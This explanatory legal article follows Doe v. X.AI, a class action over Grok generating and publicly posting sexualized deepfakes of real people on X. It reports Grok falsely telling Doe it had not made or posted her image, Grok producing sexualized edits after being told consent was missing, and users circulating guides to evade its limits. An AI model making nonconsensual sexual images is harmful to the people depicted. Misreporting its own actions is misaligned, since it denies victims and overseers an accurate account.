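# Doe v. X.AI: the class action over Grok's "undressing" images

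## The photograph, the lawsuit and where it stands

*Doe v. X.AI Corp.* is a lawsuit in the federal trial court in San Jose, California, over sexualized images that Grok, an AI chatbot, made from photographs of real people. Grok's maker, xAI, is one of Elon Musk's companies and built the chatbot into X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Users of X can tag @grok in a post with a request, and Grok replies publicly. For about two weeks around the turn of 2026, every user, paying or not, could have Grok edit a photo this way, and a great many asked it to undress people, most of them women. The resulting images are deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings altered or generated so that a real person seems to appear or act in a way they did not. Making a clothed person in a photo look naked or nearly naked is called nudification.

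A South Carolina woman sued xAI on 23 January 2026 as "Jane Doe", a placeholder American courts use when a party's real name is kept out of the public file. Three more people have since joined her, and they want to sue on behalf of everyone in the United States whom Grok depicted in "undressing" images without consent. The judge, P. Casey Pitts, has ruled on the names they may use and on whether the case stays in California. No court has decided whether xAI broke any law.

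The case keeps its original title, though the company has changed its name more than once since Doe sued. Musk folded xAI into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, according to *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED.

### Doe's account

Almost everything public about what happened to Doe comes from the *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which her law firm, Berger Montague, filed to open the case. On 2 January 2026 she posted a photo of herself, fully clothed, on X. The next morning she found that Grok had used the photo to make an image of her in a revealing bikini and had posted it publicly. She had not agreed to this. The image had no mark showing that it was fake or that Grok had made it.

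Another user of X had asked for the image. Doe does not name that person and is not suing them.

Doe began reporting the picture to X almost at once, but X refused to take it down. She also complained to Grok through the interface that X provides. Grok replied that it had not made the image, had posted no images since 1 January and could not generate or edit images. It also apologised and called what had happened to her "invasive". In Hendrix (2026), *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, the editor of the news site Tech Policy Press cautions that chatbot answers of this kind are typically unreliable. That seems right, because a chatbot composes plausible text and need not have access to a log of what its account has posted. The denial is therefore better evidence of how little Doe could do than of who made the picture, since the account that had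 posted the image offered her no working way to get it removed.

She kept reporting the picture to X several times a day, and X removed it on the third day. More than one hundred people had viewed it by then. Doe missed four hours of work on 3 January and about one hour on 5 January, without pay. She spent the time trying to get the picture taken down, telling people she knew that she had not taken such a photo of herself, and coping with the stress. She says she panicked at the thought of who might see it and worried that her employer would treat it as a breach of its conduct rules. She still fears that someone saved a copy or will have Grok alter the picture further.

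These are allegations, and no witness has yet testified about them in court. The press coverage does not corroborate them, because the reporters took Doe's story from the complaint. Much of her account should still be easy to check, since X and xAI presumably hold records of the original post, the request, Grok's public reply, the view count and each of Doe's reports. Proof of her distress and lost hours will depend more on her own testimony.

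### Who is suing whom

The defendants are X.AI Corp. and its wholly owned subsidiary X.AI LLC, both Nevada companies with a principal address in Palo Alto. Doe did not sue Musk or X, although X hosted the picture and at first refused to remove it.

The complaint doesn't say why Doe sued xAI rather than X, but its structure suggests a reason. It alleges that xAI owns Grok, that xAI's employees run Grok's integration with X, and that Grok both made the picture and posted it. It also lists as a defect that xAI did not design Grok to delete its own posts when the person depicted asks, which makes the slow removal a fault in Grok too. The case therefore doesn't depend on what X did as a host. Her lawyers probably intended this, because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally stops online services from being treated as the publisher of content that someone else provided. That law would have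 been an immediate obstacle to a suit against X, but her lawyers can at least argue that it doesn't protect the company whose software produced the picture.

To bring a claim against Musk, Doe's lawyers would have had to allege that he himself acted wrongfully, because owning or running a company does not by itself make a person liable for what the company does.

Other plaintiffs have named more defendants. Oregon sued over Grok's images in November 2026, and its attorney general named X Corp. and SpaceX as well as the two Grok companies, as Silverman (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*.

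Berger Montague, an American firm that brings class actions, represents Doe. On its page about the case, the firm states that it has become interim class counsel. This court appointment lets one firm act for a proposed group before the judge has decided whether the group may sue together. It has no bearing on whether the claims are good.

### What a complaint does, and whom a class action covers

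A civil case in an American federal court begins with a complaint, which sets out the facts the plaintiff alleges, the legal claims she thinks those facts support, and what she wants the court to order. She does not have to prove any of it yet. After that, the parties mostly proceed by motion, which is a formal request for the judge to do something, such as move the case to another court, pause it (a stay), or dismiss it.

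In a motion to dismiss, usually the first test of a complaint, the defendant argues that the law gives the plaintiff no remedy even if every fact she alleges is true. If a claim survives, the case moves to discovery, in which the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses.

In a proposed class action, one or a few people ask to sue on behalf of a larger group. The group is not a party until the judge certifies it, allowing the case to proceed for everyone in it. Judge Pitts has not yet decided whether to do so. Doe proposed two groups in January. The first covers everyone in the United States whom Grok depicted, without their consent, in sexualized or revealing deepfakes that it "created and disseminated". The second is defined the same way but limited to South Carolina, as a fallback in case the judge finds that California law cannot govern everyone's claims.

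CyberScoop's early report, *Undressed victims file class action lawsuit against xAI for Grok deepfakes*, wrongly stated that at least 100 people were in the lawsuit, which had one plaintiff in January. The figure comes from the Class Action Fairness Act, which Doe relies on to sue in federal court. The Act requires a proposed class of at least 100 members, more than $5 million at stake, and parties from different states. Her lawyers estimate the class at "hundreds" in one passage and write of "thousands" of harmed women in another. Both numbers look low beside the millions of sexualized images in the estimates the lawyers cite.

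### The eleven claims

The January complaint contains eleven claims. In plain terms, Doe alleges the following.

1. **Design defect.** xAI planned Grok in a way that made it unreasonably dangerous, without safeguards that other companies use.
2. **Manufacturing defect.** In the alternative, Grok was already defective when it left xAI's hands, because it makes and publishes such images.
3. **Negligence.** xAI failed to take ordinary care to protect the people whose photos Grok alters.
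4. **Public nuisance.** By releasing Grok on X without guardrails, xAI unreasonably interfered with the peace, privacy, comfort, health and safety of the public at large.
5. **Appropriation of likeness.** xAI used people's likenesses without permission to sell Grok, which judge-made privacy law forbids.
6. **Right of publicity.** The same use broke a California statute on the commercial use of a person's likeness, under which an injured person can recover at least $750.
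7. **Defamation.** The images gave viewers the false and damaging impression that the people in them had posed for such pictures, and had done so willingly.
8. **Intentional infliction of emotional distress.** xAI behaved outrageously, and either meant to cause severe distress or ignored a strong likelihood of it.
9. **Intrusion into private affairs.** xAI invaded people's privacy by creating sexualized or revealing pictures of their bodies.
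10. **Privacy under the California constitution.** The same conduct violated the right to privacy that the state's constitution guarantees.
11. **Unfair competition.** Making money from these images was an unfair and unlawful business practice under California law.

Most of the eleven claims rest on old, general doctrines. None rests on a statute written for sexual deepfakes, although such statutes exist. The second claim alleges a manufacturing defect, which ordinarily means that one unit differs from its design, like a cracked bottle. That conflicts with Doe's main allegation, that Grok worked as xAI built it to work. Lawyers often plead a weaker theory beside a stronger one in case the facts turn out differently, and Doe's lawyers label the manufacturing-defect claim as an alternative.

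The sixth, tenth and eleventh claims depend on law specific to California, and Doe brings them only for herself and the nationwide group. If the judge decided that California law does not apply to people in other states, those three claims would be most at risk.

She asks for damages, for the revenue that xAI made from the practice, and for orders that would stop it.

### Three more plaintiffs and an amended complaint

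Doe's lawyers amended the complaint in the spring, as the legal news service MLex reported on 1 May in *X.AI faces amended US claims over Grok deepfakes* (2026). In January they had accused xAI of exploiting the appetite of "the internet" for humiliating sexual images. In the amended passage MLex quotes, they accuse xAI and "its founder Elon Musk" of exploiting the appetite of "predators" for such images of "real people, including children".

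The other three plaintiffs appear to have joined the suit with this version of the complaint. Doe was the only plaintiff in January, and by mid-May the press was writing about a group. All of them use pseudonyms. KQED has given the fullest account of who they are.

Ohio Doe's story is similar to Jane Doe's, except in scale. She posted a photo on X on 1 January, and over the next two days Grok made and publicly posted at least six altered images of her. New Jersey Doe posted a photo on 4 January and found two altered images the next day. New Jersey Doe was shirtless in the original photo, whereas Jane Doe was fully clothed in hers. Ohio Doe and New Jersey Doe both reported the images to X.

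South Carolina Roe, by contrast, alleges that someone she knew used Grok in private to turn pictures of her as a minor into sexual images. The images never appeared on X, and nobody alleges that she used it. She learned of them after Jane Doe sued, when the authorities arrested that person on charges related to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The term covers sexual imagery of minors, including imagery that AI makes from real photos.

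The January complaint alleges that Grok makes the pictures and then posts them publicly from its own account. Roe's allegations include no public post. She also fits awkwardly into the class that Doe first proposed, because its definition covers images that Grok "created and disseminated", and giving a file only to the person who asked for it barely counts as dissemination. But she never accepted X's terms of use, which xAI has invoked against the other three, and the law treats sexual images of minors far more severely than a picture of an adult in a bikini.

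Reports conflict over whether all four plaintiffs are women. *Nudified deepfake victims in suit against xAI can remain anonymous*, a post on the law blog internetcases, refers to Jane Doe "and three other women". KQED refers to New Jersey Doe as "he". KQED is more likely to be right, because its reporter went through the filings plaintiff by plaintiff and consistently used "he", while the blog described the whole group in half a sentence. The difference has no legal effect, since the proposed groups cover "all persons", but if KQED is right, the January complaint's language about the exploitation of women and girls does not fit him well.

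The reports do not list the amendment's claims or class definitions, so any of the eleven claims above may have changed, as may the definition that fits Roe poorly. The defendants seem to be the same. Five weeks after the amendment, the litigation newsletter Mealey's still referred to two companies that operate Grok, in *Entities Behind Grok AI Contest Need For Pseudonymity In Deepfake Suit* (2026). KQED later confirmed that Musk is not a defendant, although the text mentions him.

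### The main steps so far

- **23 January 2026.** Doe files the complaint, and the case receives the number 5:26-cv-00772.
- **By 1 May.** The plaintiffs file the amended complaint.
- **By 18 May.** xAI opposes the use of pseudonyms, according to the case page that the legal news service Law360 keeps under the title *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al* (2026).
- **By 9 June.** xAI files a further brief asking the judge to make one plaintiff use her real name. Internetcases identifies her as South Carolina Roe.
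- **30 July.** Judge Pitts lets all four keep their pseudonyms. He found their fear of retaliation reasonable, as Kim (2026) reported in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.
- **28 September.** Judge Pitts refuses to pause the case or send it to Texas, as reported in Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. xAI had pointed to X's terms of use, which require users to sue in northern Texas, and to related criminal proceedings.

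As of early December 2026, the September ruling is the latest step the press has covered. The press has reported no motion to dismiss, class certification ruling or trial date. xAI has lost two procedural rulings, neither of which decided whether any of the eleven claims is legally sound. Courts usually decide that on a motion to dismiss.

### What xAI has said in public

When a reporter asked xAI about the new lawsuit in January, the company replied with an automatic email that read "Legacy Media Lies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Because the reply was automatic, it isn't evidence of how the company views Doe's allegations.

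Musk commented on the wider controversy before she sued. On 14 January he posted that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and put the number at "literally zero", CyberScoop reported. His statement concerned what he knew about nude images of minors, and did not address the pictures of Jane Doe and Ohio Doe. He posted it before Roe learned of the images of her.

The company, by then using the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, gave a fuller answer in November in response to the lawsuits by Oregon and Virginia. In the statement, which Silverman quotes at length, a spokesperson called sexual content involving minors abhorrent and said that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. The spokesperson blamed users for making such material by "deliberately violating our Terms of Service" and working to get around the safeguards.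 When some of them succeeded earlier in the year, the spokesperson said, the company acted promptly to tighten its protections.

Doe's account does not fit that description well. The statement concerns people who set out to defeat the safeguards of Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. Doe alleges that somebody asked @grok for the picture in an ordinary post, and that xAI had no effective safeguards to prevent it. The statement also refers to "explicit" images, and a bikini picture may not count as explicit under xAI's rules or under the law. The company's position still bears directly on her case, because if the users who typed the requests are the wrongdoers, then the person responsible for Doe's picture is the stranger she has not sued.

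## How Grok altered and posted images on X, and how many

Who is responsible for Doe's picture depends partly on what Grok did between a stranger's request and the finished post.

### From a photo to a public reply

A user replies to someone else's photo on X, tags @grok and describes a change. An image model then makes an altered version, which the @grok account posts as a public reply in the same thread. The model at the time was Aurora, xAI's own image generator, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article by the AI education company DeepLearning.AI.

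For *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the European nonprofit AI Forensics collected 50,000 image requests made to Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 95% of the mentions of @grok were replies to other people's posts. Grok carried out simple, direct requests, so users did not need to trick it. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that Grok typically refused to produce nudity but would put the person in a photo into revealing clothes, which matches the picture Doe describes.

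This process doesn't include asking the person in the photo for permission. More than two dozen attorneys general later called on xAI to let all X users control whether Grok can edit their content, according to *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, from the D.C. Attorney General's office. Their request suggests that X had not already offered an adequate control.

A request to @grok was enough to both make the picture and publish it, whereas an ordinary photo-editing app returns the result privately and lets the user decide whether to show it to anyone. The result also appeared beneath the original photo, where the pictured person's own followers were likely to see it.

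Taking the post down may not have removed the picture either. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that studies online abuse, found that images remained available at their direct web addresses after X removed the posts, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. If Doe's picture was among them, anyone with its address could still have opened it after the third day.

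### Grok's own app and "spicy" mode

People can also use Grok without posting anything on X, either on Grok.com or in its app. On 4 August 2025 xAI launched its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, with a "spicy" mode for nude or otherwise sexualized material. Doe's complaint describes the launch and cites a reporter who obtained topless videos of a famous singer that month without asking for nudity.

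Grok Imagine produced far more explicit material than the @grok account did. AI Forensics analysed two thousand conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Users can keep such images private or share them through Grok.

Doe's lawyers write at length about "spicy" mode, but nothing in her account suggests that anyone used it on her photo. The mode is better evidence of what xAI was willing to let Grok make than of how her picture was made. South Carolina Roe's allegations are closer to private use, since the images of her never appeared on X.

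Users can also reach Grok through a tab on X itself, without tagging the chatbot in a post. The limits X announced in January were not the same for every route.

### When X opened the feature to everyone

Sources disagree about when users could first tag @grok to edit an image. Doe's lawyers write in one paragraph of the complaint that paying users of X got the feature around August 2024, and in another that xAI added it in December 2025. KQED reports that paying users got it in December 2024. xAI does not appear to have published a date that settles the question. Some version of the feature was working well before the winter of 2025, because according to Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that assesses technology for children, people had used the @grok account to make sexual deepfakes since the summer of 2025.

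Sources agree more closely on when the feature opened to all users. Doe's lawyers date it to 24 December 2025, and Virginia's lawsuit against Musk's companies also places it in December, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate says users first saw the feature on 29 December, The Independent reported. The difference doesn't matter for Doe, because she posted her photo on 2 January.

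On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, or about 35,000 a day. Over the next nine days it posted more than 4.4 million, or about 490,000 a day. These counts come from a *New York Times* investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The reporters connect the increase to Musk's post. The timing supports this, but the feature had also just become free, and the counts alone can't separate the two causes.

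By 3 January, the day Doe found her picture, the @grok account had posted that there were "lapses in safeguards" and that a fix was urgent, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). The chatbot wrote this post, as it did the denial Doe received, so the post is weak evidence of what xAI's staff knew.

### The limits of 8 and 14 January

On 8 January X restricted image generation through @grok to paying subscribers. Free users who asked for an image received a reply saying so, with a link to subscribe. AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, both European groups, date the change to 9 January, most likely because it took effect late on the 8th in America.

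Requests seem to have slowed after this, judging by the lawyers' own evidence, although Doe's lawyers contend that requests "did not slow down". They cite an estimate that Grok was still making 1,500 such deepfakes an hour on 9 January. An analysis that *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites put the peak, about a week earlier, at as many as 6,700 an hour. The two estimates may not have counted exactly the same thing, but Conger and colleagues also found that the restriction significantly reduced the number of images. The lawyers' claim that X put the capability behind a paywall instead of removing it is better supported.

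X announced broader limits on the evening of Wednesday 14 January, US time, so some accounts date them to the 15th. News reports often combined the separate parts of the announcement. X's safety team wrote that the @grok account would no longer edit "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". CP24's *Elon Musk’s Grok can no longer undress images of real people* (2026) quotes the next sentence, which applies the ban to all users, including paying users. X did not limit this ban geographically.

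X would block users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to the statement quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). This location-based block applied to making new pictures from a description, rather than altering photos, and covered both the @grok account and the Grok tab on X. Users would now need a subscription to generate even permitted images through @grok, TechSpot (2026) reported.

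Doe's lawyers treat the two rules as one. They write in the complaint that xAI stopped Grok from editing such photos "in some locations, but not others", and that the policy did nothing to halt the images in the United States. The X post they cite does not support the first statement. The @grok account edited a photo of Doe, and X announced that it had banned such edits by that account everywhere.

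The Washington Times (2026) noted on 15 January that, according to multiple reports, users could still get around the announced ban. In the AI Forensics sample from the turn of the year, about half of the images from Grok's public account showed people in minimal clothing, but by 13 and 14 January fewer than 10% did. Part of that fall came before the announcement, so xAI had probably already begun to change Grok's behaviour. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that @grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also reported that the new limits did not apply to Grok's app or website.

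### Two estimates of the number of images

The complaint contains two estimates of how many sexualized images Grok posted during the surge. The *New York Times* estimated 1.8 million or more and the Center for Countering Digital Hate just over three million, but they counted different things. AI Forensics had measured a share, not a total, from a slightly earlier period.

| | Conger and colleagues, *New York Times* | Center for Countering Digital Hate | AI Forensics |
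|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images examined | 525,000, posted 1 to 7 January | 20,000, chosen at random | 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of women, men or children | People in minimal clothing |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| All images posted | 4.4 million | About 4.62 million | No total |
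| Estimated number | 1.8 million | 3.0 million | No estimate |

The *Times* got the total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. It then ran the 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find pictures containing women and another to judge whether a picture was sexual. It checked a selection by hand and called the result conservative.

The Center also used an AI tool, but its definition of a sexualized image was broad enough to include a realistic picture of a man in swimming trunks. According to Engadget, the Center counted photorealistic pictures of a person in a sexual position or situation, pictures showing sexual fluids, and pictures of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes.

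Doe's lawyers quoted both estimates correctly in the complaint, but they put both percentages after the *Times*'s total of 4.4 million, which applies only to the *Times*'s estimate. The Center used a larger total. Its results, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, show 12,995 sexualized images in the sample of 20,000, or 65%, and an estimate of 3,002,712 for all of X. Those figures imply a total of about 4.62 million, whereas 65% of 4.4 million is 2.86 million. The Center's period began two days before the *Times*'s, which could account for the extra 0.2 million.

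Most of the gap between 1.8 million and three million disappears when the comparison is limited to women. Almost two million of the Center's images showed women, The Independent reported, which is up to 43% of its total. In the AI Forensics sample, 53% of images showed people in minimal clothing and 81% of those people were women, which also comes to about 43%. The *Times* found at least 41%. All three used software to classify the images, so they could share some errors. Still, using different samples and definitions, all three found that sexualized or scantily dressed women appeared in roughly two-fifths of what Grok posted.

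The Center's main figure has a margin of error of less than one percentage point either way, because it comes from a random sample of 20,000. The Center's estimate that about 23,000 images showed children is less precise, because it rests on 101 pictures in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and misjudged ages could shift the estimate further.

### Why neither figure counts people depicted without consent

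The estimates count images rather than the people Doe wants to represent, and one person can appear in many images. Ohio Doe alone alleges at least six, so three million images might show far fewer than three million people. Conger and colleagues mention an older example, a forum for sexual deepfakes that hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about eleven each. That forum specialised in deepfakes, so its ratio may not hold for Grok, but it gives an idea of how much the two counts can differ.

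The estimates don't show how many images were made without consent. Engadget noted that the Center did not look at the requests behind the images, so its figure mixes altered photos of real people with images of invented people that Grok made from text alone. The figure would also include images made for people who asked Grok to alter their own photos. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, which he shared, fits the definition. The *Times* also judged images by what they showed, without checking whether anyone had agreed to them.

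AI Forensics found that nearly all mentions of @grok were replies to other people's posts, which is the best clue to how often consent was missing. The evidence is indirect, because a reply may concern a photo of a third person or a film still, and friends may ask for pictures of each other as a joke they all enjoy. But the finding makes it unlikely that most users were editing their own photos.

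Other errors lower the estimates. Both cover only public posts by the @grok account over about a week and a half and leave out everything people made in Grok's app or on its website. They would therefore miss the images of South Carolina Roe. Both estimates cover X worldwide, while the proposed class is limited to the United States.

Counting the people depicted without consent would require matching each image to the request that produced it and to the photo Grok altered. xAI is far better placed to do this than any outside researcher, if it has kept the records. Until someone does, the estimates support Doe's claim that the practice was enormous, but they don't show how many people are in her class.

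### Tests after the January limits

Journalists soon found that the private routes still worked. A male reporter for the technology site The Verge uploaded photos of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothing. It did so for free in the app, on the website and through the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. The website didn't require an account. He had consented to the use of his own photos, but Grok had no evident way of knowing who he was.

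After X announced the limits, nine Reuters reporters ran dozens of controlled requests to test how Grok responds when told that consent is missing. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) summarised the tests in early February. One reporter told Grok that the colleague in the photo did not consent, and Grok produced sexualized images of him anyway. It produced more after the reporter wrote that the colleague had seen them and was crying. Grok declined other requests, but the reporters could not always tell whether a safeguard had worked, because it sometimes returned only an error message or pictures of what seemed to be a different, invented person.

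In June the magazine WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some looked like photographs and others were stylised. Guides to evading Grok's limits were circulating openly. InternetUA's *ШІ Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reported that some of the material became unavailable after WIRED contacted xAI. The finding is stronger evidence that xAI was still hosting such images than that Grok would still make them, because a picture found in June could be months old. By then, Canada's privacy commissioner had stated in preliminary findings that there was no evidence yet that the new limits were effective.

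None of these later findings shows @grok again publishing altered photos on the scale of early January. That helps xAI against one part of Doe's suit, her request for a court order to stop the practice, because the company can argue that it has already stopped @grok from publishing altered photos in the way that harmed her. Her lawyers can answer that xAI could allow this again, and that the same software went on altering photos elsewhere.

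Oregon and Virginia took up this dispute in their November lawsuits. Virginia alleges that X's January statements about the limits were "false, deceptive or misleading", and that users could still make such images through the separate app and website. OPB noted that both states rely heavily on investigative reporting by news outlets, so their complaints should not count as independent confirmation of that reporting. In response to the suits, the company also said that it acts against the accounts of people who try to break its safeguards and notifies law enforcement, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*.

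## Whether Grok or its user made the image

A stranger asked for the picture of Jane Doe, and Grok generated it. If the law treats the stranger as the picture's only source, Section 230 could end much of Doe's case before the court considers how carefully xAI designed Grok. If xAI counts as a source too, it loses that defence and has to answer the claims on their merits.

No court has decided in Doe's case whether Grok or its user made the image. xAI has argued about pseudonyms, a transfer to Texas and a pause, but neither KQED nor Law360 has reported a filing relying on Section 230. xAI can still raise that defence, most likely in a motion to dismiss. In early January, while the images were still spreading, Swift (2026) wrote in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* that American courts had yet to decide whether a generative model creates content or only hosts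 it. Since then, a judge in the same federal district has ruled on a similar question in a case about AI-generated advertisements.

### The three requirements

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind the court in San Jose, divides the main provision of Section 230, subsection (c)(1), into three requirements. Judge Danielle Forrest (2025), in *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc*, restated them:

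1. The defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", which roughly means an online service.
2. The plaintiff's claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker.
3. The information came from "another information content provider".

xAI has to establish all three. It should have little trouble showing that Grok is an online service, because many people use it at once through xAI's servers. The provision also covers users of online services, and the @grok account is a user of X.

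Whether Doe treats xAI as a publisher depends on the claim. Judges ask where the company's alleged duty comes from and what the company would have to do to fulfil it. If xAI could fulfil the duty only by monitoring or removing other people's posts, the claim treats it as a publisher. Defamation is the clearest example among Doe's claims, because the wrong is publishing something false. Her claims about Grok's design are harder to classify, because xAI could have prevented the picture from being made. South Carolina Roe's allegations are even further from publishing, because they include no public post.

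Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property law, which may include the right of publicity, but Doe's claim under the California statute would probably not qualify. The Ninth Circuit held in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007) that the exception covers only federal intellectual property law.

The main dispute is likely to be over whether someone else provided the picture.

### How Roommates.com defined a content provider

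Under the statute, an information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. The words "in part" allow one picture to have two providers. Even if xAI showed that the stranger was responsible for Doe's picture, it would still have to show that it was not partly responsible itself.

Read broadly, "development" could cover almost anything a website does, since every site gives users a way to enter and submit content. The Ninth Circuit set a limit in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), a case about a roommate-matching site. To register, users had to give their sex and sexual orientation and say whether they would bring children, and the site used the answers to decide which listings to show people. As ABA Journal's *En Banc Court Puts Roommates.com on the Hook in Fair Housing Suit*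 summarised the ruling, nobody could lawfully ask a prospective tenant these questions in person or by phone. The court held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory profiles and so had no protection for them, though it remained protected for what users chose to write in a blank comment box.

The case produced the material-contribution test. A service helps to develop content if it contributes materially to what allegedly makes that content unlawful, and ordinary help with posting is not enough.

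The judges illustrated the test with a website that edits a user's message. The site keeps its protection if it corrects the spelling or trims the message for length, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a work of art, because that edit makes a harmless message defamatory. Grok's alleged edit of Doe's photo had a similar effect, since she posted a harmless picture of herself and is suing over the alteration. The comparison is imperfect because the judges imagined a site that made the change on its own initiative, while a user asked Grok to alter Doe's photo.

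### The argument that Grok is only a tool

Musk has repeatedly held the people who request such images responsible for them, according to Mother Jones' *Tennessee Teens Sue Elon Musk’s xAI Over Child Sexual Abuse Images* (2026). xAI's lawyers could fairly easily turn that view into a Section 230 defence. The stranger picked Doe's photo, decided to make it revealing and wrote the instruction. Nobody at xAI chose her or knew about the request. Grok carries out harmless requests by the same process, so on this argument it is a neutral tool that one person misused.

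Doe's own complaint contains some of the facts xAI would need to argue that the user made the image. In it, her lawyers at Berger Montague describe users who "flooded" Grok with requests, and say Doe was disgusted at the thought of what the person who had asked for her picture was doing with it.

xAI could also cite *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com*, a Ninth Circuit decision from 2003. Someone had created a false dating profile of an actress, partly by answering the site's questionnaire, and the court held that Section 230 protected the site. Five years later, in the Roommates.com case, the court kept that result but narrowed the reasoning. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2008) noted that the judges now explained *Carafano* by the fact that the user had made the profile "without prompting or help from the website operator". They also rejected any suggestion that a company is automatically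 immune because the content originated with somebody else. Pointing out that the stranger had the idea is therefore not enough for xAI.

*The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring, makes a broader case for protecting generative AI. It relies partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 decision in which the Supreme Court treated Twitter's recommendation algorithm as a passive means of delivering what users had written. The decision is weak support for xAI because the Court was deciding whether Twitter had aided terrorists, and did not interpret Section 230. Twitter's algorithm also delivered posts that already existed, whereas no revealing picture of Doe existed until Grok generated one.

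### The argument that Grok created the picture

On Doe's account, the stranger supplied words and she supplied the photograph, which showed her fully clothed. Neither contained the exposed body or the bikini that made the altered picture revealing, so those must have come from Grok.

Doe says she was afraid people would believe she had posed for the picture, and Grok contributed the realism that made this possible. If the user's request had only appeared as a crude line of text under Doe's photo, it would have been offensive, but no one would have taken it for a photograph of her. This seems to me the best argument on either side, because it identifies what xAI's software added and ties it to the alleged wrong, as the material-contribution test requires.

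Doe's lawyers also rely on one of Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot along with each user's request. xAI publishes some of these prompts. In the one that Berger Montague quotes, xAI tells Grok that it has "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless other instructions impose some. The lawyers conclude that xAI expressly programmed Grok to make any adult sexual content a user wanted.

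That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Roommates.com required its users to answer the disputed questions, while this instruction only permits sexual content, much of which is lawful. The cited file's name also suggests that it belongs to a model called Grok 4.1 Thinking, and the lawyers do not explain whether the same instruction governed photo edits by @grok. If xAI's records show that it did, the company will find it harder to present Grok as neutral. Doe's argument about what Grok added to the photo does not depend on the instruction.

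The plaintiffs' lawyers emphasize that Grok posted the pictures from its own account. This is of limited use against Section 230, because the law exists to protect those who publish other people's material. If the user alone had created a picture, xAI could still claim protection for posting it.

Several commentators favour Doe's view of authorship. An article in the libertarian magazine *Reason* praises Section 230 for making the modern internet possible, but argues that a chatbot is itself the content provider for what it produces. Villanueva (2026) is more cautious, saying in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* that the law becomes less straightforward when Grok answers factual questions on X, because the platform's own output may be part of the dispute.

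The same question arises in xAI's free-speech challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudification. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that any speech interest belongs to Grok's users and not to xAI. xAI might want to use that argument in San Jose, although users can have an interest in an image without being its only creators.

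### A host, a crop and an invented body

Three ways of handling a photo show where the line probably falls.

In February 2026, a federal court in northern Texas held that Section 230 protected X after someone uploaded a performer's commercial pornography without his consent (Goldman, 2026, *Publicity/Privacy Rights Archives*). X hosted the material but had made no part of it. If the stranger had altered Doe's photo at home and posted the result, X could have relied on the same protection.

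An online photo editor that applies a user's crop should keep its protection, because the user chooses exactly what to remove and the software adds nothing to the picture. This is true even though a crop can mislead people, for instance by removing the part of a scene that explains someone's behaviour.

A photo of a clothed person doesn't show the body underneath, so a generative model that replaces the clothing with skin produces a plausible body from patterns in its training images. The user decides what kind of picture to request, but the model determines nearly all of the detail. In Doe's case that detail made the picture both false and revealing, so xAI looks responsible for it at least "in part".

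Adding something new cannot be the whole test, because the addition may have nothing to do with why the content is unlawful. A filter that brightens a photo may change every pixel, and a spelling checker may add letters to a message, but neither change makes the content unlawful. If the stranger had painted a false body onto the photo and asked Grok only to sharpen the result, Grok would still have produced new pixels, but xAI would have a much better defence.

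### Rulings on AI-generated advertisements

The closest decision so far is *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, from the Northern District of California, where Doe is suing. The plaintiffs lost money in a stock scheme that fraudsters advertised on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool used AI to generate some of the ads' text and images.

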